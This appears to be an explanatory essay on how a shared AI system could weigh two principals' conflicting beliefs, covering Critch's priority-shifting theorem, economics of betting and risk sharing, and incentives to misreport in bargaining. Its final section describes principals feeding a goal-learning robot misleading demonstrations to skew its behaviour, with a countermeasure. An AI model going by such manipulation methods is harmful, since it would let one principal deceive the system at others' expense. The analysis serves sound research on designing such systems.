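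The ratio of 61 to 1 is typical, but it occurs only when exactly 35 of the 50 cakes are red. If 30 or fewer are red, which happens about 8% of the time, Bob has the larger weight after 50 cakes despite being wrong about the odds. Occasionally, an unusually large number of red cakes produces an enormous ratio, which raises the mean to about 1,670 to 1.

Each principal expects to come out ahead. If Bob were right that half the cakes are red, the typical ratio after 50 cakes would be about 78 to 1 in his favour. Both are therefore willing to sign, and at least one of them will probably be disappointed.

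A larger starting weight does not remain an advantage for long if the other party's forecasts are consistently more accurate. If Bob began with ten times Alice's weight, she would typically catch up after 28 cakes. A party that is confident in its forecasts might therefore give up a lot of starting weight to secure a long-lasting agreement.

Neither principal has to be exactly right. If 60% of cakes are red, Alice's prediction of 70% and Bob's of 50% are both off by 10 percentage points. The right measure of their errors is *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. By this measure, Bob is slightly closer, so the weights shift towards him by only about 0.0024 per cake.

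Principals who cannot settle a disagreement before they sign can limit their losses by allowing for the possibility that they might be wrong. Suppose Bob begins by treating every possible proportion of red cakes as equally plausible and revises his forecast after each cake. If he and Alice start with equal weights and 35 of the first 50 cakes are red, her weight is then only about 6 times his. After 500 cakes, 350 of them red, it is about 20 times his. If Bob had stuck to 50%, it would be more than 10¹⁷ times his.

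### The 2018 experiment

Desai and colleagues built a small system that follows the theorem and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple grid world in the OpenAI Gym software. The system moves north, south, east or west until it reaches a goal. Every move succeeds in the deterministic version of the world, but in the slippery version a move fails with probability 0.2 and the system ends up in the wrong neighbouring square.

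The grid has two goals. Principal 1 wants the system to reach goal 1 and believes moves always succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery. The system always knows which square it is in, so it is uncertain only about which principal's model is right. Its initial probability for each model was that principal's starting weight. A planning method called point-based value iteration used 331 sample beliefs to work out what the system should do in each square as those probabilities changed.

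In the first run, the world was deterministic. The system started towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move was slight evidence against Principal 2's slippery model. After eight successes in a row, at about the ninth frame of the recording, the system changed course and went to goal 1. If Principal 2 gave each move an 80% chance of success, those eight successes multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25⁸, or about 6.

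The second run used the same policy in a slippery world. The first move failed, which Principal 1 had considered impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the system went to goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Under this policy, a principal who assigns zero probability to an event agrees to lose all influence if it happens.

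A losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation, though neither principal in the experiment could do so. Desai and colleagues therefore also measured how the losing principal would judge the agreement as it played out. At each point along the route, they averaged the rewards from 100 simulations in the world that the losing principal believed in. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until about frame 9 because Principal 2 still expected moves to start failing, which would have kept the system on course for goal 2. The expected reward fell sharply when the system turned towards goal 1. In the second run, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first failed move.

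The experiment confirms that a planner can carry out priority shifting in a small problem, but it provides little evidence about larger ones. The conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues noted that the grid had very few states and that the system could see all of its surroundings, although the theorem also covers systems that cannot. One reviewer wanted tests in more varied environments and a more significant application.

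The reviewers also questioned how the system would get the principals' beliefs. Real principals may not want to reveal them, or may be unable to express them as precise probabilities. One reviewer suggested using methods for planning with imprecise probabilities instead. The same reviewer objected to calling the work reinforcement learning, because the system calculated a policy from two models it received in advance rather than learning from rewards by trial and error.

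These limits matter for applying the 2018 method to a modern AI system. A language model acting for two companies would need a way to calculate how probable each company's beliefs made a long series of emails, documents and search results. Planning would also be harder than in the grid world. Grand-Clément showed that the problem is NP-hard when the principals have different models, so a practical system would probably have to approximate the best policy.

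### What economists had already found

As far as two of the reviewers knew, the result was new for systems that make a series of decisions. Economists had studied closely related problems since the 1960s, in work on how people with different beliefs share risk.

In 1968, the economist Robert Wilson asked when a group that shares risk efficiently can choose among joint investments as if it were one person, with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. He called the group a *syndicate*. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) illustrates the problem with two investors whose payoff may depend on an unknown number *s* between 0 and 1. The first considers all values equally likely. The second considers high values more likely, with a probability density of 2*s*. Both have logarithmic utility, so the same percentage change in wealth matters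 equally to them however rich they are.

One efficient contract gives the second investor a share of 2*s*/(1 + 2*s*). The second investor considered *s* = 1 twice as likely as the first did, and gets two thirds of the payoff if it occurs. The second investor considered *s* = 1/4 half as likely as the first did, and gets one third if it occurs. The shares follow the ratio of the two investors' probabilities, as the weights in Critch's theorem do. Yet the pair can evaluate joint investments as if they were one person with logarithmic utility and the average of their beliefs. If the second investor's utility is instead the square root of wealth, no single person's utility and beliefs fit the pair's choices.

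Wilson concluded that a group with differing beliefs can act as one person only if each member's share is linear in the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983): linear sharing is sufficient, but it is necessary only under stronger conditions, such as when the group must be able to act as one person whatever its members believe. Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) had already derived formulas that combine the members' beliefs and attitudes to risk in a case with a series of decisions.

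A shared AI system with one utility function and one set of beliefs would be easier to specify than one that keeps two models and changes its weights. Wilson's results give some conditions under which the simpler design would be enough for joint investments. The results help little with the cake, where the only decision is how to divide it.

The closest match to priority shifting comes from research on financial markets. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives the condition for dividing consumption efficiently among traders over time. At each date, the product of three factors must be the same for every trader: the trader's weight, the probability the trader gave to the history so far, and the value the trader places on consuming slightly more at that date. The first two factors are the same as in Critch's theorem.

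In the simplest version of this model, traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. The ratio of two traders' wealth then changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities, so Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner. If Alice and Bob were such traders and her weight had grown to 61 times his, he would get about 1.6% of total consumption, whereas their robot gives him nothing once the ratio is above 2. A losing trader always keeps something because, under logarithmic utility, the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as a trader's consumption approaches zero.

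Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation in their model, whether someone's consumption eventually shrinks to nothing depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient traders, this happens to those with less accurate beliefs. The result would therefore also apply to a shared system that distributed consumption efficiently among its owners under the same conditions, including that total resources stay within fixed limits.

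A principal whose forecasts are wrong more often may still keep its influence over a shared system if it cares much more than the other about the distant future. In the example with red and green cakes, Alice gains about 0.082 per period in the logarithm of the ratio. If she values each period's consumption at 0.9 of the previous period's, Bob can keep up by valuing it at about 0.977.

Critch's work goes beyond these models because it allows decisions that the parties cannot divide smoothly and lets the system's actions affect what it observes. It also gives a procedure that a machine can follow at each step. But the long-run consequence for a principal with inaccurate beliefs is much the same, and the economic models show it more clearly than the short run in a grid world does.

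Blume and Easley also found that less accurate traders may survive when markets are *incomplete*, meaning traders cannot bet on every event they disagree about. Principals who worry about losing all their influence could similarly limit the bets that a shared system settles. Each would give up some of the gain they expect, so they would need a criterion for when that is worthwhile. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes one for financial markets.

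## Deciding which bets the system may settle

Alice and Bob each expect 27 points if the robot settles their bet on the cake's colour, and 20 if it cuts the cake in half. The theorem implies that they miss out on expected gains under any policy that ignores their disagreement. But they cannot both be right about the colour, so it is not obvious that they should want those gains.

Suppose Alice and Bob both believe the cake is red with probability *r*. The bet is then worth 30*r* to Alice and 30(1 − *r*) to Bob, while splitting the cake equally is worth 20 to each. Alice prefers the bet only if *r* is above 2/3, and Bob only if *r* is below 1/3, so no shared belief would make both of them prefer it.

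Each must also think the deal is bad for the other. By Alice's odds, she gains 7 points from the bet and Bob loses 17, because he has only a one-in-ten chance of the cake. By Bob's odds, it is the other way round.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions considers building a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group dislikes the traditional way of life and wants the bridge because it expects the neighbour's goods and people to end that way of life. The other group treasures the tradition and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. Both groups prefer the bridge, but at least one is wrong about what it will do.

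Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. The citizens' reasons conflict, so an outsider who wants to act on them needs some further principle to choose between them.

This argument concerns whether outsiders should endorse a bet. Mongin separates it from the democratic principle that a people may carry out what it decides together. Alice and Bob own the robot, so their agreement may entitle them to the bet even if nobody else has reason to think it wise. Mongin also calls unanimity spurious when everyone knows the consequences but people value them differently. This is harder to accept for a contract, since the parties to almost any trade want it for different reasons and neither has to be mistaken.

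### Averaging the beliefs

Spurious unanimity also causes a technical problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) showed that when people's beliefs and tastes differ, a planner with one utility function and one set of probabilities cannot respect every preference they all share and also give weight to everyone's beliefs and tastes.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the requirement to respect every shared preference. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each thinks his own chance is that high, so a planner who respected this shared preference would have to rank the duel above calling it off.

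The *restricted Pareto condition* covers only options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. The condition provably holds exactly when the planner's probabilities are a weighted combination of the individuals' probabilities and the planner's utilities are a weighted combination of the individuals' utilities.

With equal weights, this planner is the compromise robot that turned down the bet earlier. Its refusal is correct by this standard, although it looked like a defect by the ordinary Pareto standard.

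The difficulty remains when people hold a range of probabilities instead of precise ones. As *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recounts, Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group can then respect both unanimity and everyone's tastes only if the ranges share at least one probability distribution. The 2025 paper proves that, under a different version of the Pareto principle, even identical ranges are not enough.

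### Two tests for a bet

Parties who only want to compare two policies do not need a complete ranking. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test with two conditions. Everyone affected must prefer the new policy given their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which all of them would prefer it.

The second condition allows deals that share risk. In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who thinks the chance is only 30%, invests the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would still want it if they both believed Agnes's figure.

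The bet on the cake fails the second condition when compared with splitting the cake equally, and this can be checked without knowing anyone's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a policy meets the condition exactly when, for every choice of weights on the objectives, its weighted total is higher than the old policy's in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the bet scores 15 whether the cake is red or green, and the equal split scores 20.

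Whether the bet passes depends on what it replaces. If Alice and Bob would otherwise scramble for the cake, and the scramble is worth 10 to each, the bet passes because at even odds it is worth 15 to each. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the new policy whichever party's beliefs are used. The bet fails this test because, by Alice's odds, it is worth only 3 to Bob, less than the scramble.

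A careless list of possible events can also let a bet pass the no-betting test. Suppose the contract mentions a gold cake, which both parties consider impossible, and the betting policy would give each of them 40 if one appeared, while the other policy would still give 20. If the three colours were equally likely, the bet would be worth about 23.3 to each, more than the 20 from the other policy, so it would pass. Gilboa and colleagues give a similar example and warn that the possible states must be defined carefully. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, add that the test may be too narrow for people who do not think in precise probabilities.

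Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it did, and Wilson was 90% sure that it did not. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expected to make $35, but together they would be $50 poorer whoever was right.

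Their *belief-neutral* test considers every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, which for the cake means every probability of red from 10% to 90%. A policy is inefficient if, for each of these beliefs, some other policy is better for one party and no worse for the other. The better policy may vary with the belief. At even odds, splitting the cake equally is better for both parties than the bet. At 90% red, the bet is worth (27, 3), but a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and half of it otherwise is worth (27, 6). The bet can be improved on in this way for every belief in the range, while the equal split can't be for any of them.

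| Standard | One policy ranks above another if | Result for the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto, ex ante | Each principal prefers it on their own beliefs | The bet |
| Averaged beliefs and utilities, equal weights | It has the higher total | Half each |
| No-betting | Each prefers it on their own beliefs, and both would on some shared belief | Neither |
| Gayer and colleagues | Each prefers it on both principals' beliefs | Neither |
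| Belief-neutral, equal weights | It has the higher total on every average of their beliefs | Half each |

The no-betting test never overrides what the parties want. Alice and Bob still prefer the bet, so the test leaves the two policies unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues call the belief-neutral test paternalistic because it does override the parties, and they intend it for cases where a planner is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted. It sometimes gives no answer. For example, if Wilson had thought the pillow was poisonous and that removing it would benefit the public, the bet would have been a net gain under his belief and a net loss under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise leaving the parties alone in such cases.

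Some bets waste nothing by either test. If nobody can cut the cake, betting on its colour and tossing a coin both give a total of 30 points. In the original example, though, Alice and Bob would each give up nearly 7 points for the robot to check the colour. Like the ruined pillow, those points would be wasted on settling the bet, leaving the two with little more than 16 points between them instead of 40.

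### The case for letting them bet

People who accept Alice as the judge of her own tastes may think she is also the judge of her own forecasts. She knows Bob disagrees, has considered his view and still wants the bet. Stopping her would replace her judgement with that of someone who may be no better at predicting cakes. A contract that rewards accurate forecasts also gives both sides a reason to improve theirs.

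Gilboa and colleagues do not accept this argument, though they recognise that others will. They find it much weaker for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund could not excuse a poor return by saying it had adopted an unusually optimistic forecast on its members' behalf. Governments and companies that commission a shared AI system are in the same position, because the citizens or shareholders who would bear the loss may not agree with the forecast.

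Bets can also make possible a deal that would otherwise fail, as they did when Alice's alternative was worth 22 and Bob's 18. Such a deal is not necessarily an improvement, since the alternatives, taken at face value, are worth 40 together and the bet yields 30. But if building separately means a dangerous race, a contract that one side comes to regret may still be much better than none.

### Critch's own view

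Critch does not recommend following the theorem. "I don't think that's how you should do things," he told Daniel Filan in a 2020 interview for the AI research podcast AXRP. He sees the theorem as describing what Pareto optimality requires when beliefs differ, and expects many bad outcomes from applying it.

Critch cares about Pareto optimality because negotiators are unsure how good each other's alternatives are, so any waste in a plan increases the risk that one of them will turn it down needlessly. But a plan can also attract people because they are wrong about it. Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose he had agreed to use a recording service because he assumed it protected his privacy, while Filan knew it did not. Both would have been happy to go ahead, and Critch would have been worse off because of his mistake. A system that follows the theorem settles a bet like this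 at every step.

Critch therefore sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their beliefs brings more of them into an agreement, but leaves those who turn out to be mistaken worse off. He thinks Harsanyi's fixed weights prevent some cooperation and that fairness should be an added constraint, but he had no formula for balancing fairness against cooperation.

Filan objected that the stock market also rewards people who know more, but is stable. Somebody who knows little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch answered that the Occupy Wall Street protests were a revolt against this kind of arrangement, and worried that the few who can afford the best predictions could end up with most of the resources.

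A shared AI system has no obvious equivalent of an index fund. The closest option is for a principal to hedge by treating many forecasts as plausible, as Bob did with the weekly cakes. Hedging greatly slowed the decline in the weight the robot gave his interests, but Alice's weight still ended up far above twice his, so the robot would give her the whole cake.

### Sharing evidence before signing

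Critch would most like the parties to have a way to share information, so that they start with the same knowledge. He thinks a designer should leave people's preferences as they are but can help them improve their beliefs.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

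Suppose Alice and Bob both first thought red and green equally likely, and each then got a tip from a different baker. Alice's tip made red nine times as likely as green, and Bob's made green nine times as likely as red. If the tips are independent and Alice and Bob both find them equally trustworthy, they can multiply the odds: 9 × 1/9 = 1. They are back to even odds, so the bet is worth 15 to each, and they cut the cake in half.

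Pooling evidence is different from averaging opinions, as an example from Mongin shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and the question is whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. For someone who drew a white ball, the total is even only if the other person did too, so they put the chance at 10%. If both say 10%, the average is also 10%. But both must have drawn white, so the total is certainly even. Once they hear each other's figures, they will work this out and change their minds.

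The restricted Pareto condition, which leads to averaging, can fail in the same way. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that the condition may force a planner to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they know. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition could instead pool their private information.

Critch considers Aumann's work an important starting point, but thinks both assumptions are very far from true of real people. Genes, culture and education give people different priors, and people usually lack common knowledge of what they disagree about. For example, two people arguing about whether a loss of privacy to AI systems would cause distress may not discover that they mean different things by "distress". In Critch's experience, longer discussion of a persistent disagreement always uncovers some confusion or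 difference in information.

His 2017 theorem keeps the assumption of common knowledge and drops the common prior. Much disagreement may remain after discussion, and Gilboa and colleagues take the huge volume of trading in financial markets as evidence that people's beliefs really differ.

### Trading information for weight

A party with useful information may want something in return for it. Critch suggests that Alice could accept a lower weight in exchange for what Bob knows. Suppose only Bob knows which of two shops has the cake. If the robot guesses, it has an even chance of coming back with nothing, so an equal split is worth only 10 points to each of them. If Bob tells it where to go, Alice could agree to an outcome worth 15 to her and 22.5 to him, which lowers her weight from 1/2 to 1/3. She gains 5 points and he gains 12.5. Bob would gain even if he shared the information for nothing,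 but he can hold out for more.

This kind of trade fails when the information would only reveal who will win a bet. If Bob has seen through the bakery window that the cake is green, he gets the whole cake, worth 30 points, by keeping quiet and letting Alice sign. If he told her, he could get at most the same 30 points, and only if she agreed to take nothing. Alice's best protection is to ask why Bob is keen to bet, and to refuse until he tells her what he knows.

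Critch proposes that each party could state what it would believe as a function of what the other believes. The procedure could then search for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose among them.

### Options for the contract

A contract can let the system settle every bet, which gives both parties the most they can expect and saves some deals that would otherwise fail. In the cake example, however, the parties end up with 10 fewer points in total, and one of them gets nothing and so will have little reason to keep to the agreement.

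If the system settles no bets, neither party can lose everything through a bad forecast. But each gives up the 7 points they expected to gain, and a deal like the one with alternatives of 22 and 18 falls through. They must also agree on one set of probabilities for the system to use. A complete ban would rule out ventures like Agnes and Barry's, so it would be better to apply the no-betting test to any policy that depends on a disputed event. The contract should compare the policy with the best one that ignores the event, since a comparison with the scramble would allow the bet on the cake.

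Capping the bets is a compromise, but a cap on the weights does not work well here. The robot always cuts the cake in half if the contract keeps the ratio of the weights below two to one, and it can settle the whole bet if the contract allows a higher ratio. Limiting the stakes is simpler, for example with a guaranteed minimum share. The parties then have to negotiate the limit, and they keep some of the waste while giving up some of the expected gain.

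The parties can address the mistakes themselves by pooling their evidence before they sign, but this takes time and may expose trade secrets or intelligence sources. Some knowledge is also hard to share. Filan pointed out that a person's sense of how an interview will go comes from a lifetime of conversations. If the parties do come to agree, they will lose any deal that depended on their disagreement.

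Pooling and capping work well together. Alice and Bob could first compare what the bakers told them, then let the robot bet one weekly cake in four on whatever they still dispute. If their beliefs still differed as much as before, each would expect 21.75 points per cake, and someone who lost every bet would still average 15.

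## Bargaining when each side has private information

So far, Alice and Bob have known each other's alternatives, utilities and beliefs. In a real negotiation, each would know mainly their own, and the agreement would depend on what they told each other. Alice could overstate what she would get without a deal, misstate how much she values an outcome, or claim to expect something she doesn't. Critch ranked this problem as the second hardest of six his 2017 theorem left open, harder than getting a machine to learn the parties' utilities.

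A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each party's best choice. None of the four fairness rules is incentive-compatible. Alice can gain under the utilitarian rule by reporting triple her true utilities, and under the other three by overstating the value of her alternative.

### Overstating an alternative

Suppose again that Alice's own robot would be worth 15 to her, that Bob has no alternative, and that they use the Nash rule, which maximises the product of their gains. If Alice is honest, they agree on (22.5, 15). If she claims that her robot is worth 20 and Bob believes her, they agree on (25, 10), so she gains 2.5 points from the lie and he loses 5. She would gain even more from a bigger lie, since claiming 28 would give her 29 and leave him with 2.

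The risk of losing the deal limits how much she can exaggerate. Suppose she thinks that Bob's alternative is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and that he will report it honestly. If she is honest too, she can expect 21.25 on average. If she claims 25, she gets either 27.5 or 25, an average of 26.25. If she claims 29, she gets 29.5 when Bob's alternative is worth 0, but when it is worth 10 there is no deal and she falls back on 15, so her average drops to 22.25. She therefore does best with a large lie that still leaves room for a deal.

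Bob can reason the same way. Suppose each has an alternative worth 10, and each must claim either 10 or 22 without knowing the other's claim.

| | Bob claims 10 | Bob claims 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice claims 10 | (20, 20) | (13, 23.5) |
| Alice claims 22 | (23.5, 13) | No deal: (10, 10) |

If both claim 22, no policy satisfies both claims, and they lose an agreement worth 20 to each. Game theorists call this *chicken*, a game in which each side wants to exaggerate if the other is honest and to be honest if the other exaggerates. If neither can predict the other, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to lie with probability 7/13, or about 54%. They then lose the deal 29% of the time, and each gets about 16.2 points on average instead of 20.

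Honest mistakes can also affect the outcome. The Zeuthen–Harsanyi theory of how bargainers make concessions is a common justification for the Nash rule. It assumes that both sides see the costs of disagreement the same way. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, showed that the theory's conclusions can change drastically if the two sides' perceptions differ even slightly.

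### Distorting utilities

The Nash rule ignores the scale of Alice's utilities, so she can't gain by tripling them, but it does respond to her attitude to risk. Suppose Bob knows that her own robot has a three-in-four chance of getting her half a cake, but not how much she likes cake. She falsely tells him that half a cake is worth only 15 to her, half as much as a whole one. Using her own robot is then worth 11.25 on the scale she reports. The Nash rule now gives her the whole cake with probability 3/8 instead of 1/4, and half of it otherwise. The agreement is worth 23.75 to her by her real utilities, up from 22.5, while Bob gets 12.5 instead of 15.

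Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied how two people misreport their preferences when they divide a single good under the Nash rule. Each does best to appear as tolerant of risk as the other will believe, whatever the other does. If neither can credibly claim to enjoy risk, both claim that each additional unit of the good is worth the same to them, and they divide the good equally.

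This deprives the robot of useful information. If Alice and Bob have no alternatives and both claim that half a cake is worth 15, an equal split and a coin toss for the whole cake look equally good to the robot. The split is really worth 20 to each of them and the toss 15, so the contract would have to require the robot to choose the split in a tie.

With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, modelled this as a game in which each side chooses what utilities to report. No report is best in all circumstances. But in equilibria where both sides claim that each extra unit of a good is worth as much to them as the last, they end up with a division they could have reached by splitting everything equally and then trading at market prices.

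*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this work to public goods, which everyone uses at once. Many of a shared AI system's decisions involve such goods, such as the temperature of a shared room. In one of the paper's two-party examples, misreporting leads to an agreement that is inefficient under the parties' real preferences, but the example relies on an unusual bargaining rule that switches abruptly from favouring one party to favouring the other.

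### Does priority shifting reward honest beliefs?

The parties can also misreport their beliefs. A conference reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues thought priority shifting removed this problem. A principal gains weight when its model predicts the observations well, so the reviewer saw no reason for it to submit a model it does not believe.

This is partly right over a long series of decisions. Suppose Alice believes that 70% of the weekly cakes are red but reports 60%. If her belief is correct, after 50 cakes the ratio of her weight to Bob's will typically be about a third of what it would have been had she reported honestly.

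But Alice wants cake, and extra weight doesn't always bring her more of it. In the single bet where she is 90% sure of red, Bob is 90% sure of green, and they start with equal weights, each expects 27 if both report honestly. If Alice instead reports that both colours are equally likely, she still gets all of a red cake, because her weight is five times Bob's. If the cake is green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, so the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

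The lie works because 90% on red is more than she needs. With Bob at 10%, any report above 20% wins her the red cake. She can move the spare probability to green, so that she keeps half the cake if it is green. Bob can do the same, and the table shows what each expects to get, given their real beliefs.

| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | (27, 27) | (18, 29) |
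| Alice reports even odds | (29, 18) | (20, 20) |

Of these two reports, each party does better by reporting even odds, whatever the other reports. If both do so, the robot cuts the cake in half and they lose the bet they both wanted, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Priority shifting therefore does not guarantee that the parties report their beliefs honestly, even in the example Critch used to introduce it. People who think the robot should not settle such bets may not mind this result, but banning the bets would achieve it more reliably.

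### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure might make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that every procedure faces a limit even in one of the simplest cases, the sale of a single object for money. They assume that:

- Seller and buyer each know what the object is worth to them, but see the other's value as random and independent of their own.
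- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both are neutral towards risk and value each extra unit of money equally.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose.
- Nobody else puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

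The proof uses the *revelation principle*. Any bargaining game can be replaced by a mediator who asks both sides for their values in confidence and then makes the moves they would have made. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, the moves it would have made in the original game could not have been its best ones. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which both sides report honestly to a mediator.

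Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mediator can encourage honest reports by ensuring that neither side's report affects the price it faces. The buyer pays the lowest report that would still have won the object, which is the seller's value. Similarly, the seller receives the buyer's value. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and somebody has to supply the missing 0.5. The average subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no honest and efficient procedure can have a smaller average subsidy.

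Without a subsidy, the parties must give up some worthwhile trades. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game in which both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object. In the equilibrium they found, a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a sale would create a gain of 0.2.

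They generally trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This loses the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades, so the parties still get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better on average for values distributed this way.

### From selling an object to sharing a system

The theorem applies most directly when one company already owns an AI system and another wants to buy it. It also covers the sale of a fixed share of control, if each company privately knows how much it values that share and the other assumptions hold.

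Alice and Bob, however, make concessions by changing the robot's policy, not by paying each other money. Giving Alice one more point takes two points from Bob on one part of the frontier but only half a point on the other. Neither the figure of 27/32 nor the proof as it stands therefore applies to the weights in an AI system. The underlying conflict remains, because a party that can improve its terms through what it claims has a reason to exaggerate, and often only the threat of losing the deal restrains it.

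The assumption that a deal may not be worthwhile also matters. If Alice and Bob both know that neither has an alternative worth more than 20, they can agree to cut the cake in half without reporting anything. Two states are in a similar position if they are certain a race would be disastrous for both and neither holds out for more than an equal share.

Efficient trade is also sometimes possible when each party has only a few possible values for the object. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probabilities. The buyer and seller can trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing.

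The cake has a similar case. Suppose each party's alternative is worth either 10 or 22, and both know these are the only possible values. Under the Nash rule, if Alice has 10 and expects Bob to be honest, she will be honest only if she thinks there is at least a 54% chance that he has 22. The deal-me-out rule, which stays as close to an equal split as the alternatives allow, lowers this threshold to 25%. If she claims 22 and Bob has 10, the rule gives her exactly 22 and him 16. By lying, she gains 2 points if Bob has 10, but loses 6 if he has 22, because they then miss a deal that would have given her 16.

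This solution fails if the alternatives can take any value. A party whose alternative is worth 22 gains nothing from the deal, so it would claim it was worth 23.

In a 1979 paper, Myerson connects these limits to Nash's theory. He removes from the feasible set every pair of expected utilities that no incentive-compatible procedure can achieve, then applies a generalised Nash rule to what remains. The parties therefore bargain over a smaller set, and the best available agreement can be one that would be wasteful if both sides knew everything.

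### Systems that learn goals from behaviour

In practice, a principal would probably not hand over a list of utilities, so the system would have to infer them from what the principal does. An *assistance game* models this process as a robot trying to help a person whose goals it does not know. When there is only one person, the two share a goal, so the person has an incentive to show the robot what they like. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the robot serves several people, who may want to mislead it.

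They applied a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. It covers collective decision procedures in which every participant always has a best choice, whatever the others do. Under broad conditions, any such procedure must be a lottery over unattractive procedures, each of which either allows only two possible outcomes or lets one person alone choose from a menu. Gibbard had voting in mind, but a demonstration affects the robot's behaviour much as a vote affects an election, so the theorem also applies to demonstrations if they have no other consequences.

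Fickinger and colleagues showed that it is easy to work out how to mislead a robot that uses a common learning method. The method finds a policy whose average behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Alice wants the living room at 22 degrees and Bob wants it at 18. If both set the thermostat honestly, the robot learns to keep the room at 20. If Alice sets it to 26 and Bob still sets it to 18, the average is 22, which is what she wants. In more complicated tasks, the manipulator can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

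Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper with the same title, tested such an attack on a grid of 30 squares. The second person did best by being honest when the two people's goals were similar, but by giving a misleading demonstration when their goals were very different.

The solution is to make demonstrations directly affect the person giving them. If Alice has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while the robot learns, she has a reason not to lie. Let β be the weight she gives to the direct results of her demonstration relative to the robot's later behaviour. In the simplest case, she demonstrates one action, and each action is worth a whole number of points between 0 and *M* to her. A misleading demonstration loses her at least β points and gains her at most *M*, so she will be honest whenever β is greater than *M*.

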